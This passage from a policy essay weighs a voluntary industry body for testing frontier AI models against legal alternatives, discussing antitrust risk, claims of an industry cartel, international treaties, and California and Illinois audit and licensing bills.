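The companies' best argument is again their expertise. Trump said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. An outside auditor who has never trained a large model could easily miss a weak safeguard, or spend the first month learning how the developer's systems work.

But governments know more than this suggests. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own tests of frontier models, and Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to work with federal agencies and US national laboratories on threats to national security. A supervisor also doesn't need to know as much as the companies. FINRA does most of the inspecting under the SEC's supervision, and the SEC mainly has to judge whether the inspections are good enough.

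Speed is also a fairly strong argument for a voluntary body. Six companies signed the accord eleven weeks after Hassabis made his proposal, and agreed dates about nine weeks later. Congress was at an impasse. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made the legislative proposals in an earlier congressional report obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". A voluntary body could also update its tests every few months, whereas a test written into a statute might be out of date before it took effect.

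So far, though, the companies have agreed quickly only on procedures. Hiring an auditor and convening a board committee are much easier than deciding which test result should stop a release. The Do Not Track group similarly made early progress on the signal but got stuck on what companies should do when they received it.

According to Fladgate, Elon Musk has suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release. This would use the industry's expertise without waiting for government, and it resembles nuclear operators' visits to each other's plants. But unlike a nuclear operator, an AI developer could win customers by exaggerating a rival's faults. Developers could also tacitly agree to test each other leniently.

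### The charge that the leading companies are forming a cartel

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but his objection, quoted in The Straits Times, is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Safety rules can protect large companies from competition because testing has fixed costs. If a month of outside testing cost $10 million for each new model, a company that earns $50 billion a year would spend 0.02 percent of its annual revenue to test one model, while a company that earns $100 million would spend 10 percent. A startup might have to give up on building a frontier model.

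Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this by exempting models below the frontier, which the body would identify using benchmarks. If only the leaders had to wait 30 days, smaller rivals would gain time to catch up. But whoever sets the benchmarks decides when a rival must start paying for tests. The authority would be easier to defend if people who don't work for its founders set the threshold and a common fund paid for smaller developers' tests.

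### The antitrust problem

Gomez's charge is also a legal problem for the companies. US antitrust law bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Three leading developers that agreed to delay their models by 30 days could be accused of withholding products from customers, even if their only motive was safety. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let developers coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that this could look like "moat digging".

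His suspicion has some historical basis. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential US fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting. Members at the meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court ruled in Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988) that this didn't protect them from antitrust liability.

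A 2004 law limits the damages that a standards organisation can face, but only if its procedures are open, balance different interests and include a right of appeal. The limit doesn't cover the companies that take part. An AI authority run by three developers alone would struggle to qualify, so its founders have a legal reason to admit other developers and civil society groups that they might otherwise leave out.

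Government supervision would offer more protection against antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that stockbrokers who charged identical, fixed commissions had not broken antitrust law, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising those charges. But supervision can be slow to help customers. They had paid fixed commissions for generations, the last forty years under SEC supervision, before the SEC abolished them in 1975.

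### Whether weak rules would displace a law

The accord includes most of the leading American developers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could reduce demand for a stricter law, as voluntary environmental programmes did in experiments.

The signatories can reply that they have not ruled out a law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". The reply is strongest for federal law, which the accord could hardly have displaced, because Trump opposed legislation and Congress was deadlocked before anyone signed.

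Some states, by contrast, are legislating. Congress has already tried to override state AI rules, as Duball notes. If members of Congress cite the accord as a reason to try again, and succeed, two pages of voluntary commitments could replace enforceable state laws. A company that sincerely regards the accord as a start could show it by opposing such a bill.

Trump's opposition to regulation also weakens the threat of it, though fear of lawsuits may partly replace that threat. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that reducing the harm from AI requires robust liability and regulation. However, a developer could cite its audit in its defence, as chemical companies could with Responsible Care.

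### The call for binding international rules

Senator Bernie Sanders has called for binding international rules. His case is strong on one point, because neither American scheme deals with developers in China or Europe, who could win customers while their American rivals wait for test results.

Hassabis hoped that an American body would become the starting point for international standards, but ITPro doubts that foreign companies would submit to US approval. The only reason Hassabis gave them to do so was access to the American market, which they would have anyway if the authority is voluntary. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries. Stan reported that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI in September.

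A treaty would take time, and the countries that matter most might not join. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain could use its G20 presidency to promote global guardrails but needs support from the United States and China. If Downs and colleagues are right about treaties, calling one "binding" would also mean little without inspections and penalties. A national body wouldn't make a treaty unnecessary, but its tests could give negotiators something concrete to adopt.

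### What legal backing would add

FINRA's most important advantages come from statute, and a legislature could give an AI body some of them without copying all of FINRA's arrangement. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private regulators, set the results they must achieve, and require companies to buy oversight from one of them. Private experts would write the detailed rules. The government would revoke the licence of a regulator that was too lenient with its clients.

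Unlike a voluntary body, this would require developers to have a regulator. But a developer could still choose the most lenient one, as Lerner and Tirole's model of certifiers predicts for companies whose products need little endorsement. The government would therefore have to check the regulators' results closely, which would require some of the technical expertise it hoped to leave to them.

In its original form, California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general license private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries or property damage, giving companies a good reason to join a strict body and stay in it. The planned authority lacks such an incentive.

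The reward weakens the threat of lawsuits, one of the few pressures that developers already face. Suppose a developer expects to pay $200 million in damages over several years, and certification would halve that. It would pay up to $100 million for the certificate, including any extra safety work. If the certifier requires only $10 million of safety work, the developer saves $90 million, and people harmed by its models could find it harder to get compensation. A bill of this kind would be beneficial only if certification is demanding and the state withdraws licences from certifiers that make it easy.

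AB 1405, another California bill, would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency, let the public report misconduct, and restrict conflicts of interest. That would fill much of the gap that Desai sees in the White House accord, because a company could no longer satisfy a commitment to independent auditing with any firm it liked. But registering auditors would not by itself oblige a developer to hire one or to act on the findings.

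Illinois takes the more direct route of requiring outside audits by law. That requirement still applies after a company leaves a voluntary body or falls out with the White House. How much the law achieves will depend, as in Gujarat, on details such as who assigns and pays the auditor.

A law can also make voluntary promises harder to break. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the members of the planned authority wrote its testing rules into their frameworks, a company that skipped the tests would be breaking California law. A million dollars is trivial for these companies, but a state investigation could expose internal documents they would rather keep private. A company could also rewrite its framework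 before breaking the rule, but it would have to do so publicly.

Some powers are hard to create by agreement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, lists gaps in AI regulation, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop. A voluntary body could help with verification and incident reports while its members cooperated. It would be least able to stop a release by a determined developer, because the developer could resign the same day. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model would still apply after the developer resigned.
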